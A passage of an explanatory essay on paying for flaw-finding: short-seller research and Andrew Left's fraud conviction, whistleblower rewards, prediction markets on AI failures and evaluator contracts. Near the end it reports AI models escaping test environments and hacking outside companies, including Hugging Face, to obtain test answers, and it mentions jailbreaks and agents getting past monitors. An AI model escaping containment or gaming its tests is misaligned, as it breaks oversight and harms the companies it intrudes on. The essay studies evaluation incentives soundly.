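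Later events confirmed the allegations in 34% of the campaigns. The other 66% were not necessarily false alarms, because many funds claimed only that a share was too expensive, which regulators don't rule on. Specific allegations, such as a claim that a product was defective, moved prices by 8%, compared with 3% for general ones.

### Attacks under false names

Appel and Fos left out anonymous campaigns, which are the most open to abuse. A hedge fund that lies may lose its investors, but a pseudonymous author can switch to a new name. In *Short and Distort*, Mitts (2020) studied 1,720 pseudonymous attacks on medium-sized and large companies between 2010 and 2017. Prices fell after the attacks and then recovered sharply. Mitts thinks the most likely explanation is that the attackers bought put options, published, and sold the options before prices recovered. He estimates the total mispricing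 at $20.1 billion, or about $12 million per attack.

The best-known reply comes from Carson Block, whose firm Muddy Waters publishes short reports. Block (2022), in *Distorting the Shorts*, reanalysed Mitts's data and raised several objections:

- Only 359 of the 1,720 authors (20.9%) disclosed a short position. Prices did not show the fall and recovery after their articles.
- The pattern came almost entirely from articles published within ten days of a company's earnings announcement, when prices and options trading are unusually volatile anyway.
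- After removing those articles and the disclosed short sellers, Block found a price movement of only −0.27% over three days for the remaining 959.
- Mitts counted only companies worth at least $2 billion. Block says the pattern disappears if the cutoff is $1.5 billion.

The first objection is weak, because a market manipulator would be unlikely to disclose the manipulation. Mitts told the *New York Times* that some of the authors could be lying. The second is much stronger, because an earnings announcement can move a price without an anonymous article. However, a manipulator might also choose to publish around an announcement, when an artificial price movement is harder to notice. The cutoff also matters, because a real effect should not disappear when the sample grows slightly.

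Both men have money at stake. Block earns his living from short selling, and he says Mitts consults for companies that short sellers have targeted. Mitts wrote that he could not prove the pseudonymous authors made the trades. His study gives good reason to distrust negative reports by people with no reputation to lose, but Block's objections make $20.1 billion an unreliable estimate of the damage.

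| Study | Who published | Companies or attacks | What happened to prices | Evidence on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ljungqvist and Qian | Small investigators with at least two targets | 113 companies | Fell 22% in three months | Official investigations disproved 19% |
| Appel and Fos | Hedge funds under their own names | 323 campaigns | Fell 7%, with no recovery | Later events confirmed 34% |
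| Mitts | Pseudonymous authors | 1,720 attacks | Fell, then recovered sharply | Inferred only from the recovery |

### The conviction of Andrew Left

Reputation does not always keep a short seller honest. Andrew Left's firm, Citron Research, published 106 of the 332 reports in Ljungqvist and Qian's sample, more than any other investigator. Left became famous for early warnings about the property developer China Evergrande and the drug company Valeant. On 1 June 2026 a jury in Los Angeles convicted him on 13 of 17 counts, one for a securities fraud scheme and 12 for securities fraud. The charges covered trades between 2018 and 2023, after the study period. Ljungqvist and Qian's results hold when Citron's reports are excluded.

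*Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Fenwick, explains that the case against Left concerned the difference between what he told the public and how he traded. He announced extreme price targets while holding orders to close his positions within hours, at prices far from those targets. He also hid his financial ties to hedge funds. Prosecutors did not have to show that his research was false, and some of the companies he attacked did later get into trouble with regulators.

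*Founder of Citron Research Found Guilty of Scheming to Manipulate Stock Market*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California, gives an example from November 2018. Left, Citron's founder, bought a position in the chipmaker Nvidia, including options that expired three days later. With the shares at about $144, he announced on Twitter that Citron was buying and expected them to reach $165 before $120. Less than two hours later, he had sold the entire position he had held before the tweet, at around $150, for a profit of at least $960,000. The next day the price was back at $144, so a follower who bought at $150 was down 4%.

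In that case Left was praising the company, but the scheme also worked with criticism. Bloomberg Law's *Short Seller Andrew Left Found Guilty of Securities Fraud* (2026) describes how he shorted Roku, a maker of streaming devices, and called it "uninvestible". According to prosecutors, he then said he was watching from the sidelines but made $700,000 from his short position that day.

Left testified that he believed everything he wrote and that no law required him to hold a position for any set time. The judge set sentencing for 31 August; the scheme count carries up to 25 years in prison and each of the others up to 20. Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left's Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print* reported six days earlier that he intended to appeal after sentencing. One likely ground is the judge's instruction that jurors could consider whether he should have disclosed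 his plan to close his positions. He had disclosed that he might trade, but prosecutors said he should have written that he would.

Other short sellers have changed their disclaimers. Muddy Waters used to say that it intended to begin closing "a substantial majority" of its position on publication, and now adds "possibly all". Frank Zhang, an accounting professor at Yale, predicts in Bloomberg Government's *Andrew Left Found Guilty in Case That Spooked Short Sellers* that the verdict will scare short sellers into silence.

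Closing a position quickly also makes a short seller's profit depend less on whether the report is true. If a false report lowers the price by 5% for two days, an author who closes the position on the first day keeps the 5%, while one who has to wait three months earns nothing and still pays the borrowing fee. A compulsory waiting period would make false reports less profitable, but it would also expose honest investigators to unrelated price movements. Disclosing the plan to close the position is less burdensome and lets readers judge how confident the author is in the price target.

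### Who exposes fraud, and what a reward changes

Short sellers mostly work from outside a company, but its employees usually have the best evidence. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Of the frauds that someone other than management revealed, employees exposed 17%, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, 7%.

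In 82% of the fraud cases with a named employee whistleblower, the whistleblower reported being fired, resigning under pressure or losing responsibilities. A reward can compensate for this risk. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Healthcare companies depend heavily on government payments, so their employees are especially likely to qualify. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries.

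That is a large difference, though healthcare may differ from other industries in ways unrelated to rewards. Dyck and colleagues also found no sign that the money encouraged frivolous lawsuits. Whistleblowers under the False Claims Act are paid only if the government or a court recovers money, so someone who invents an accusation is unlikely to profit.

In 2010 Congress gave the SEC a similar scheme. A whistleblower whose original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million receives between 10% and 30% of what the agency collects. According to its annual report for 2024, the SEC has awarded more than $2.2 billion since the scheme began. Requiring a successful case does not stop people from sending bad tips. The agency received nearly 25,000 tips that year, more than 14,000 of them from two people, and as at curl, somebody still had to sort through them.

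### Protection without pay in AI law

The main recent AI whistleblower laws and bills protect people from retaliation but do not pay them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, forbids large developers to punish certain employees who report catastrophic risks, and requires a channel for anonymous reports. An employee who wins a lawsuit can recover legal fees. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would give employees who suffered retaliation their jobs back, with back pay and damages. The European Union's AI Act relies on its general whistleblower directive, which also offers protection but no reward.

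Another 2025 bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay people who report illegal exports of AI chips a share of the resulting fines. It would not reward an engineer for reporting that a safety test was misleading.

Adding a reward to the California law would make little difference. The law limits fines to $1 million per violation, so a 30% share would be at most $300,000 per violation, which is probably less than many researchers at leading AI companies earn in a year. Rewards also depend on someone having broken a law. If a developer honestly publishes a poor evaluation, or withholds a finding it has no duty to disclose, there is no fine to share.

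An insider at a listed developer may already have a claim under the SEC scheme if the company misled investors about safety. In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported on a complaint to the SEC alleging that OpenAI's agreements had made employees give up their right to such rewards. OpenAI said that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights and that it had removed some restrictive terms from its exit agreements. The size of any award would depend on the penalty for deceiving investors, which could be large for a harmless exaggeration and zero for a dangerous flaw that the company had mentioned in its filings.

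### Short reports on AI companies

Short sellers have already attacked companies that benefit from enthusiasm about AI, but mainly over their accounting. Fortune (2024) describes a report by Hindenburg Research on Super Micro, which makes servers for AI companies. Hindenburg interviewed former employees and customers and accused the company of manipulating its accounts. The shares fell by as much as 26% the next day. Accounting Today's *C3.ai plunges after short-seller alleges accounting issues* describes a similar accusation against C3.ai, which makes AI software for businesses. Kerrisdale Capital claimed that C3.ai had used aggressive accounting to reach analysts' forecasts, and C3.ai's shares also fell 26% in a day.

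Spruce Point Capital came closer to assessing a product in its report on Tempus AI, a healthcare data company. According to Benzinga, Spruce Point wrote that demonstration videos called into question the accuracy of the company's data collection and AI services. But watching a company's videos is a much weaker test than trying its product on patients' records. The rest of the criticism was commercial, including a claim that AI applications brought in less than 2% of revenue. Phillips, in *Tempus AI hammered by short seller's report*, likewise quotes warnings about accounting and suspicious partnerships. The shares were down almost 17% that day, but the drop doesn't show how much the doubts about the AI contributed.

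Many investors are betting against technology companies for other reasons. S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Short interest in IT stocks reaches 13-month high in January* (2026) reports that average short interest in North American technology companies rose from 4.99% to 6.44% of their shares in a year, as companies prepared to spend record amounts on AI. An investor can make that bet without knowing anything about the models' safety.

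### Why a safety flaw may not move the share price

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, so investors can now bet directly against a leading AI developer. Early trading shows how much other factors move the price. Almazora (2026) reports in *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO* that the shares fell 8.5% on the second day, during a wider retreat from AI companies. On 24 November they dropped about 12% to around $76, below the offer price of $83. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) gave no clear cause. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* that three brokers remained positive about the company.

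*Fortune* reported that by 4 December the shares were about 45% above the offer price, or roughly $120. An investigator who had found a real flaw in Claude and shorted the shares at $76 would have lost $44 a share, or 58%, by then if the finding had not moved the price.

A serious flaw could easily have too small an effect on a developer's share price to notice. Suppose investors expect a flaw to cost a developer worth $1 trillion about $2 billion in fines and lost sales. The share price should fall by 0.2%, which is less than a fortieth of Anthropic's fall on its second day. The investigator in the first example, who spends $60,000 for a 30% chance of success, would have to short $100 million of stock to break even.

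A model's failure can also harm shareholders much less than it harms everyone else. If criminals use a model to attack hospitals, the hospitals and their patients bear most of the losses unless a court makes the developer pay. Even then, shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares. A dangerous capability may even raise the share price, because a model that is very good at breaking into computers is probably also good at programming, which customers pay for.

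Government action can make a flaw expensive for shareholders. If Anthropic's shares had been trading, a short seller who knew about Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 before the export controls might have made a large profit. But if the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic says, that profit would have come from predicting the government's reaction rather than from judging the danger correctly.

The evaluators who know most about unreleased models generally could not make this bet, because anyone who trades on important confidential information in breach of a duty to keep it secret risks prosecution for insider trading. That would apply to METR's team inside Anthropic, and probably to hunters who sign a non-disclosure agreement for a private bounty. Short selling can therefore pay mainly for tests of products already on sale, by people who cannot see the training records, internal models or redacted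 evidence.

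## Prediction markets on AI failures

So many things affect a company's share price that a serious safety flaw may barely move it. A prediction market lets people bet on the flaw alone. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if a named body confirms a particular failure by a particular date, and nothing otherwise. For example, a contract might pay if the British AI Security Institute reports a universal jailbreak of a certain model before 31 March. If the contract trades at 10 cents, traders collectively put the probability at about 10%.

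That reading is only approximate. *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* points out that the price can be biased if traders are buying protection. A hospital that relies on the model might pay 15 cents for a contract it expects to be worth 10, much as people pay more for insurance than they expect to get back.

### How a sponsor pays for a forecast

Few people may want to trade on one model's safeguards, so a buyer could wait weeks for a seller. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, designed an automatic trader that is always willing to deal, using the logarithmic market scoring rule. A sponsor covers its losses. Let q₁ be the number of "yes" contracts it has sold and q₂ the number of "no" contracts, which pay $1 if nobody confirms the failure. The cost function is

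C(q₁, q₂) = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b))

and each buyer pays the amount by which the purchase raises C. The current price of a "yes" contract is

p = e^(q₁/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b))

The sponsor chooses b, the liquidity. When b is larger, it takes more money to move the price.

With b = $1,000, a trader who raises the price from 10% to 30% buys about 1,350 contracts. The first costs 10 cents and the last 30, and together they cost 1,000 × ln(0.9/0.7) = $251. If the true probability is 30%, the contracts are worth 0.3 × 1,350 = $405 on average, so the trader expects to gain $154. The trader can sensibly spend at most that much on the testing behind the estimate, which might pay for an hour or two of an expert's time.

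The sponsor can lose at most $693 (1,000 × ln 2) if the market opens at 50%. If it opens at 10% and the failure happens, the loss can reach $2,303.

A market that pays for serious testing has to be much larger. In the earlier example, an evaluator could search for a serious flaw quickly for $10,000 or thoroughly for $40,000. Suppose a later check will reveal the truth, the market opens at 50% and only one trader searches. The trader will choose the thorough search only if b is above about $98,000. At that level, the sponsor loses about $41,500 on average and $68,000 at most.

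The bounty for the same search cost $48,000 on average and paid nothing when the search found no flaw. In the market, a trader who searches thoroughly and finds no flaw can expect to make about $24,000 by betting that the system is sound. However, the trader must stake about $108,000 and loses all of it one time in six. A small nonprofit could not take that risk often.

### Buying first and disclosing afterwards

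A trader who has found a jailbreak can buy contracts at 10 cents, show the jailbreak to the institute and collect $1 for each. With b = $1,000, buying until the price reaches 99% costs about $4,500 and earns a profit of about $2,290. The market then works like a bug bounty with a reward of up to b × ln(1/p), where p is the price before the trader starts buying. The reward is at most $2,303 if the price was 10%, $693 if it was 50% and $105 if it was 90%, so the market pays most for flaws that traders thought unlikely.

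This bounty has some advantages over the ones that developers run. The developer can't reject the report or declare it out of scope, unless it also wrote the contract or decides when to pay. People who hold "no" contracts have a reason to expose a false report, so the market rewards investigators on both sides. But the finder has a reason to keep quiet while buying, and users remain exposed to the failure meanwhile.

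A trader who can cause the failure has the same motive. This is mostly harmless for the jailbreak contract, because the sponsor wants the jailbreak demonstrated to the institute. A contract on an AI system shutting down a hospital's computers would be dangerous, because someone could profit by causing the shutdown. An engineer could also buy contracts and then delay a repair. Sponsors can avoid much of this danger by writing contracts on controlled demonstrations instead of real harm.

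Developers may want to push the price down. If the true probability is 30%, a developer can move the price from 30% to 10% at an average loss of $154, which a company worth a trillion dollars could easily afford every day. Another trader can earn that $154 on average by pushing the price back up, so manipulation gives honest traders a reason to investigate. This defence works only if somebody is watching the market and has money to trade.

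### Optimism in company markets

Several companies have run prediction markets in which employees bet on whether projects would succeed. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) studies these markets at Google, Ford and an anonymous basic materials producer. A 2013 draft by Cowgill and Zitzewitz identifies the third company as Koch Industries and gives detailed results.

Google's markets were open to all employees, and 1,465 of them traded between April 2005 and September 2007. They used an artificial currency that they could exchange for tickets in a raffle, with $10,000 in prizes each quarter. Contracts on the outcome that was best for Google cost about 10 cents more per dollar than they turned out to be worth. The excess depended heavily on the topic:

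| Subject of the Google market | Excess price of the best outcome |
|---|---|
| Finishing a project on time | 24 cents |
| Product quality | 9 cents, possibly due to chance |
| Demand for products | 4 cents, possibly due to chance |
| News outside Google | −11 cents |

The optimism was strongest where employees controlled the result. Some may have bet on their own deadlines to impress managers, and others may have been overconfident. Members of a project's team and their friends made about a tenth of the trades and tended to bet optimistically. Mood also seems to have affected prices. When Google's shares rose by 2%, contracts on good outcomes cost 3 to 4 cents more for about a day.

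The bias was about 21 cents at the start of the period and had disappeared by the end. Traders with good past results tended to bet against the optimistic outcomes and kept earning more, while less successful traders tended to leave. A market should correct bias this way, but the correction took time. Within a single market, the optimism was small in the first few trades and grew as trading continued, so a market with many trades could still be biased.

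Koch's markets showed almost no optimism. They covered events outside the company, such as inflation and commodity prices, and a small group of chosen experts traded in them for nearly five years without prize money. At Ford, contracts on whether focus groups would like new car features were overpriced by about 11 cents. But betting on success at Ford always meant buying, so a general preference for buying over selling could also explain the overpricing.

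Despite these biases, the markets were more accurate than the alternative forecasts. Their average squared error was about a quarter lower at Google and Ford, and 8% to 9% lower at Koch. At Ford, the alternative forecasts came from a professional sales forecaster, and the sample was so small that an improvement that large could be due to chance.

An AI developer's market on whether its next model will pass a safety test would resemble Google's markets on deadlines. Employees would influence the outcome and care about it, and a new market would have few experienced traders to correct them.

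Managers may also dislike a market's forecasts. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers asked for a market to be closed or limited after it forecast trouble with a project. One of those projects became a well-known disaster. But at Google, an executive joked about being "outraged by the lack of brown-nosing" after employees correctly bet for six quarters that the company would fail to fill a senior post. Google then changed its plans and filled it. A developer that controls an internal market can use it to learn about a flaw, but can also close the market before anyone else learns about the flaw.

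### Markets compared with surveys

*Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2015) compared a prediction market with a survey of the same psychologists. Participants first estimated the probability that published findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the experiments, then traded on the outcomes. The final market prices correctly predicted the outcome for 71% of 41 findings, compared with 58% for the survey.

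The traders were too optimistic about research in their own field. The average price implied that 55% of the findings would hold up, but only 39% did.

The markets' advantage over surveys shrank with more data. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) combined four such projects covering 103 findings. Market prices correlated with the outcomes at 0.58, and average survey answers at 0.56. A sponsor that already knows which experts to ask may therefore do nearly as well with a questionnaire, which needs no trading system.

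These traders could do little except judge the published papers, because the replications were still under way. The comparison therefore tested how well a market combines existing opinions. The main reason for using a market to find AI flaws is that the chance of a profit may lead people to run new tests, and the comparison could not show whether it does.

### Böhme's contracts on software vulnerabilities

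Rainer Böhme, a computer scientist, proposed a market on security flaws in *A Comparison of Market Approaches to Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2006). An exchange would sell two contracts on a precisely specified version of a program. One would pay €100 if an attack that took control of the program existed on a certain date, and the other would pay €100 if none did. A trusted third party would test the proposed attacks.

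Unlike a bounty, the contract price would reflect good news as well as bad. Insurers could use the contracts to limit their losses, and a software company could buy the "no" contract to show confidence in its product. It could also pay its programmers partly in "no" contracts, so that they would lose money if they wrote insecure code.

The wording of such a contract would determine whether its price was useful. People now report so many minor flaws in curl that a contract paying out on any vulnerability would trade close to its full value, which would give users almost no information. A contract on serious flaws, which are rarer, would be more informative, but somebody would have to rate the severity of each flaw. If curl's own developers did so, they could decide which traders won.

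Böhme's design suits AI models in one respect, because a developer can freeze a model just as it can specify a version of a program. The exchange would also need to specify how often a jailbreak must work and what counts as dangerous help.

### What people bet on in 2025 and 2026

Public prediction markets have grown greatly, but mostly on subjects other than AI failures. Asterisk (2026) examined the two largest, Polymarket and Kalshi. Sports made up about 90% of Kalshi's trading volume, and sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections made up more than 80% of Polymarket's. Several dozen markets tracked AI, and about $25 million was traded on which company would have the best model by a certain date.

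Those markets provide little information about safety or capability. Many of them depend on Arena, a website where people vote for the chatbot answers they prefer. Arena scores can be tied, and Mousterou (2025) noted that a Polymarket contract on the top model for January 2025 would settle a tie by alphabetical order. Google's Gemini was the favourite at the time, at 83%.

Markets on AI failures are much smaller. Accrue lists a Polymarket contract that pays if an American prosecutor charges an AI system with a crime by the end of 2026. Its trading volume was $38,000 in total and zero in the previous 24 hours. *Will AI be directly responsible for causing an accident*, a market on a site that uses play money, is about an accident with at least 500 deaths before 2028. Its price was 21%, but only six people had traded.

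Most prediction markets have little money in them. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) counted 435,672 markets that Polymarket settled between January 2021 and mid-March 2026. The average trading volume was $108,866, but the median was $5,817.

A small market can miss a danger that experts would take seriously. Kalshi's weekly COVID-19 markets in 2021 averaged about $8,000 of trading each. According to Asterisk, one contract on whether German cases would exceed 35,000 in a week stood at 3% a week before the Omicron variant arrived, and cases did exceed that number. Asterisk also found no case in which journalists had first learned of a story from a prediction market. A danger usually has to be in the news before it attracts enough traders, which is too late for finding a flaw nobody knows about.

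In Asterisk's data, prediction markets with more trading were more accurate if they lasted at least 90 days, but shorter markets showed no clear relationship between trading and accuracy. The article's author runs a company that competes with these markets by selling AI forecasts, but also built Google's current internal market and hopes that public ones will improve.

AI researchers have been reluctant to bet even when asked. Welty, Paritosh and Bollacker, in *Betting on bets*, describe three years of collecting scientific wagers about AI for a magazine column. Everyone liked the idea, but the column had published only three full bets by 2021. Each took several months to write, and researchers risked being publicly wrong without earning the credit a journal article brings.

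*We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* proposes that AI companies, other large technology firms and charities pay for larger markets. Polymarket already lets sponsors reward people who offer to trade at good prices. These rewards would help with thin trading, but a developer that sponsored a market on its own failures would have a conflict of interest. It could choose an easy question, or stop paying once the price became embarrassing.

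### Disputes over what happened

Traders can bet large sums on an event and still disagree about the result. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) put the trading volume of disputed events on Polymarket at about $972 million. In one market, people traded $242 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that the result was first "yes" and then, after nine days of disputes, "no".

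A Kalshi employee decides such cases. On Polymarket, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote, and those on the losing side forfeit some of their holdings, as *Mantic Monday* explains. This rewards voters for predicting the majority, even when the majority is wrong. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* adds that large holders may vote on markets in which they have placed bets.

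AI failures are harder to define than lawsuits. The play-money market *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* excluded accidents caused by operator, driver or user error. Many accidents involve both a bad recommendation from a machine and a person who should have questioned it, so this rule leaves many cases open to dispute.

*Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* has a different problem. Its creator ruled that deaths from self-driving cars would count cumulatively, even if the cars were safer than human drivers. The probability of a "yes" would therefore rise as safer self-driving cars replaced human drivers and saved lives. The creator or the site's moderators decide borderline cases.

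Naming one authoritative source makes a contract clearer but gives people a reason to manipulate that source. a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail* describes a contract on territory in Ukraine that depended on an online map, which someone allegedly edited to change the result. A contract that depended on a developer's safety report would have a similar weakness, because the developer could decide what to include. *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* warns against relying on anything that a single company discloses voluntarily. For now, following that advice rules out contracts on most failures inside AI companies.

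### Insider trading by AI company staff

The people who know most about a model's flaws work for its developer or have signed an agreement with the developer. OpenAI fired an employee who had used confidential company information on prediction markets including Polymarket, according to a *Wired* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The company did not disclose which bets the employee had made.

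There may have been others. Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading* reports that Unusual Whales, a financial data company, flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts around OpenAI events since March 2023. The company looked at signs such as account age and bet size, which suggest inside knowledge but don't prove it, since a lucky newcomer can show the same signs.

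The largest known case involves Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, though the bets were not about AI. American prosecutors charged him with fraud and money laundering in May 2026. *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges that he used confidential data to risk about $2.75 million on Polymarket in late 2025 and made about $1.2 million. The bets were on Google's annual list of popular searches, according to Sidley's *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that one was on the musician d4vd to top the list when the market probability was near zero. Spagnuolo asked the court in September to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

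Insider trades can make prices more accurate. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* notes that prediction markets have courted insiders for this reason. If an engineer who had seen a hidden flaw bought contracts on it, outsiders would see the price rise even if the developer had redacted the evidence from every report.

Outsiders lose money on average when they trade against insiders, so they may stop trading. If prices can reveal confidential findings, developers also have another reason to give outside evaluators less access. Google avoided part of this problem in its early internal markets by leaving out the topics that mattered most to its share price.

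With the developer's consent, a sponsor could legally use inside knowledge by running a private market for evaluators who already have access. The evaluators could then trade on what they had found without breaking their agreements. However, the public would learn the price only if the developer allowed it.

### Why catastrophe contracts cannot pay

A contract on human extinction can never pay its buyer. The same problem affects contracts on lesser disasters that would destroy the exchange, the banks or the value of money. If a trader thinks an AI catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening, and that they would then have only a 10% chance of being able to collect and spend the winnings, they would pay only about one cent for a contract that pays $1. Sellers would be happy to supply it, because they keep the money if nothing happens and probably never have to pay if something does. The price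 would therefore be low even if every trader thought the risk was high.

Long delays let wrong prices persist even when the exchange survives. If a contract pays a dollar in nine years and its true probability is 5%, a buyer who could earn 4% a year elsewhere would pay less than 4 cents for "yes" and about 67 cents for "no". Because the two prices add up to a dollar, nobody has a reason to correct a "yes" price between about 4% and 33%. An exchange can reduce this problem by paying interest on traders' money.

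Exchanges may also refuse to pay out on deaths or to host markets on them. Under its terms, Kalshi did not pay out when Iran's leader, Ayatollah Khamenei, died, according to beSpacific's *Polymarket hosts a future hellscape* (2026). 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026* reports that Polymarket removed a market on nuclear explosions that had attracted nearly $1 million of trading within hours.

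A sponsor can instead offer contracts on smaller failures that might come before a catastrophe, such as an AI agent getting past a monitor in a controlled test. An independent laboratory could confirm the result within weeks, and the winners could collect their money, which they might not survive to do after a catastrophe. The market price would reflect only the chance of a failure in the test, so someone would still have to judge how much that failure raises the risk of a catastrophe.

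## Contracts and insurance that tie an assessor's pay to failures

A sponsor can use a contract to tie one chosen assessor's pay to failures, whereas a prediction market pays whoever trades on them. The assessor gets access to the system and has to deliver a report. The sponsor can pay a bonus for each flaw found or charge the assessor for each flaw missed. A law can also require developers to carry insurance, so that the insurer who judges the risk has to pay for the damage.

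### A fee plus a bonus for each error

Researchers at the University of Bern are trying the bonus on scientific papers. Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* describes the ERROR project, which the psychologist Malte Elson and two colleagues launched in February 2024. Elson complains that scientists find mistakes by luck. One example is a 2010 economics paper that influenced European austerity policies. A key calculation included only 15 of the intended 20 countries, and nobody knew until a student tried to reproduce the results for a class assignment three years later.

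ERROR picks highly cited papers, so far mostly in psychology, and asks the authors for permission, data and code. It pays in Swiss francs, each worth about $1.16 at the time:

- A reviewer gets up to 1,000 francs for checking a paper, whatever the result.
- The reviewer also gets a bonus for errors, which rises with their seriousness to a maximum of 2,500 francs.
- The author gets 250 francs for sharing data and answering questions, and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none.

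Unlike a bug bounty, the basic fee pays for a written report even when the paper is sound. It doesn't make evaluators search harder, because they receive it whether or not they find a flaw. In the earlier example, where a thorough search costs 40, the bonus must still exceed 120 to make that search worthwhile. Adding a fee of 40 raises the sponsor's average bill from 48 to 88, but an evaluator who searches thoroughly and finds nothing no longer loses money.

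ERROR's first review appeared in May 2024. Russ Poldrack of Stanford University found only minor errors in a 2018 paper by the neuroscientist Jan Wessel, who then ran a simulation that put the chance of at least one remaining error at 96%. ERROR hoped to review 100 papers in four years, or about one every two weeks. By July 2025 it had published four reviews, one of which found a major error affecting a core conclusion, according to a letter from Elson that Gelman (2025) published in *The ERROR project*. With only four reviews, the true rate of major errors could be anywhere from under 1% to about 80%.

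Getting authors' consent has been a bigger obstacle for ERROR than money. By August 2024, authors had agreed to a review for only 17 of 134 selected papers. Most of the others never answered, and some had lost their data or said they couldn't legally share it. Authors who expect a reviewer to find errors are presumably less likely to agree, so ERROR probably reviews better papers than average. It also struggles to find reviewers, because those with the right skills are often junior researchers, and a bonus of 2,500 francs is poor compensation for angering a professor who may later sit on a hiring committee.

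ERROR started with 250,000 francs, or 2,500 per planned review. The reviewer's full fee and the author's first payment leave 1,250 francs per paper for bonuses, before running costs. If many papers had serious errors, ERROR would need more money or would have to grade the errors leniently. An AI developer with a fixed testing budget would also be tempted to grade leniently, so someone else should hold the bonus money and decide how serious each flaw is.

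A reader of Gelman's blog suggested that an author could cheat by making mistakes on purpose, tipping off a friend and splitting the bonus. One of ERROR's leaders replied that authors can't nominate their own papers or choose their reviewers. The pair would also have to wait until the paper became influential, and would then split at most 2,500 francs for discrediting it. An engineer who left a flaw in an AI model could share a much larger reward with a tester, perhaps within weeks, so keeping developers' staff out of the choice of tester matters more in AI evaluation.

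METR and Transluce take no fee from the developers they assess, and the large AI bounties pay nothing for an unsuccessful search, so none of them uses ERROR's combination. ERROR has applied for funding to cover AI research, but it would be checking papers about AI rather than the systems themselves. In *ERЯOR*, Elson, Hussey and colleagues say they want to estimate whether the benefits of paying for error detection exceed its costs, including the cost of later research that builds on wrong results, but four reviews are too few to show this.

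### A penalty for each flaw missed

In another proposal for AI evaluators, which resembles a warranty, a developer pays an ordinary fee for an assessment, and the evaluator pays back a much larger sum if a failure it missed later becomes public. The evaluator earns the most from a system that is sound, so it has a reason to search even when it expects to find nothing.

In the running example, a quick search leaves an undetected flaw 35% of the time. A thorough one costs 30 more and leaves one 10% of the time. If every missed flaw eventually comes to light, a penalty above 120 makes the thorough search worthwhile, just as a reward above 120 does. In general the penalty M must satisfy

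M > 120 / s

where s is the chance that a missed flaw becomes public. If only one in ten does, the penalty has to exceed 1,200. The evaluator would then owe that sum about once in every hundred contracts, or 12 per contract on average, and would need a fee of at least 52 to cover this and the cost of searching.

Few evaluators could pay what such a contract might make them owe. If the evaluator in the example has only 500, it can't lose more than that, so a quick search becomes the better choice even though the contract makes it liable for 1,200. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes many real assessors as relatively small. Even METR's $71 million in new commitments is less than 5% of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in one legal settlement.

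Even if evaluators could afford a larger penalty, a developer that received more for a missed flaw than the failure cost it would profit from the failure. It might then stop repairing flaws that the evaluator had overlooked, or hide flaws during the assessment. The penalty must therefore stay below the developer's own loss, which may be much smaller than the harm to everyone else.

The evaluator can also cheat by listing every flaw it can imagine. A report with 400 vague warnings misses almost no flaws, but the reader learns very little from it. To prevent this, a sponsor would have to limit the number of warnings, charge for false alarms, or ask for a probability for each warning.

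Once the report is finished, an evaluator under a penalty contract loses money if a flaw becomes public, so it has a reason to keep quiet about anything it discovers later. Two incidents from the summer of 2026 show why this could matter. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to their test. Anthropic then searched its records and discovered that its own models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. Nobody had noticed at the time, and the public learned of it only because Anthropic chose to disclose it. An evaluator who had approved Anthropic's containment under a penalty contract would have been better off if the company had said nothing.

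That evaluator might not have had to pay anyway. It could have blamed a contractor who had accidentally connected Anthropic's test environment to the internet, though Anthropic could reply that good containment should survive such a mistake. The contract's wording matters just as much. If testers of Fable 5 had guaranteed only that it had no universal jailbreak, they would have owed nothing when Amazon's narrower jailbreak took the product off the market.

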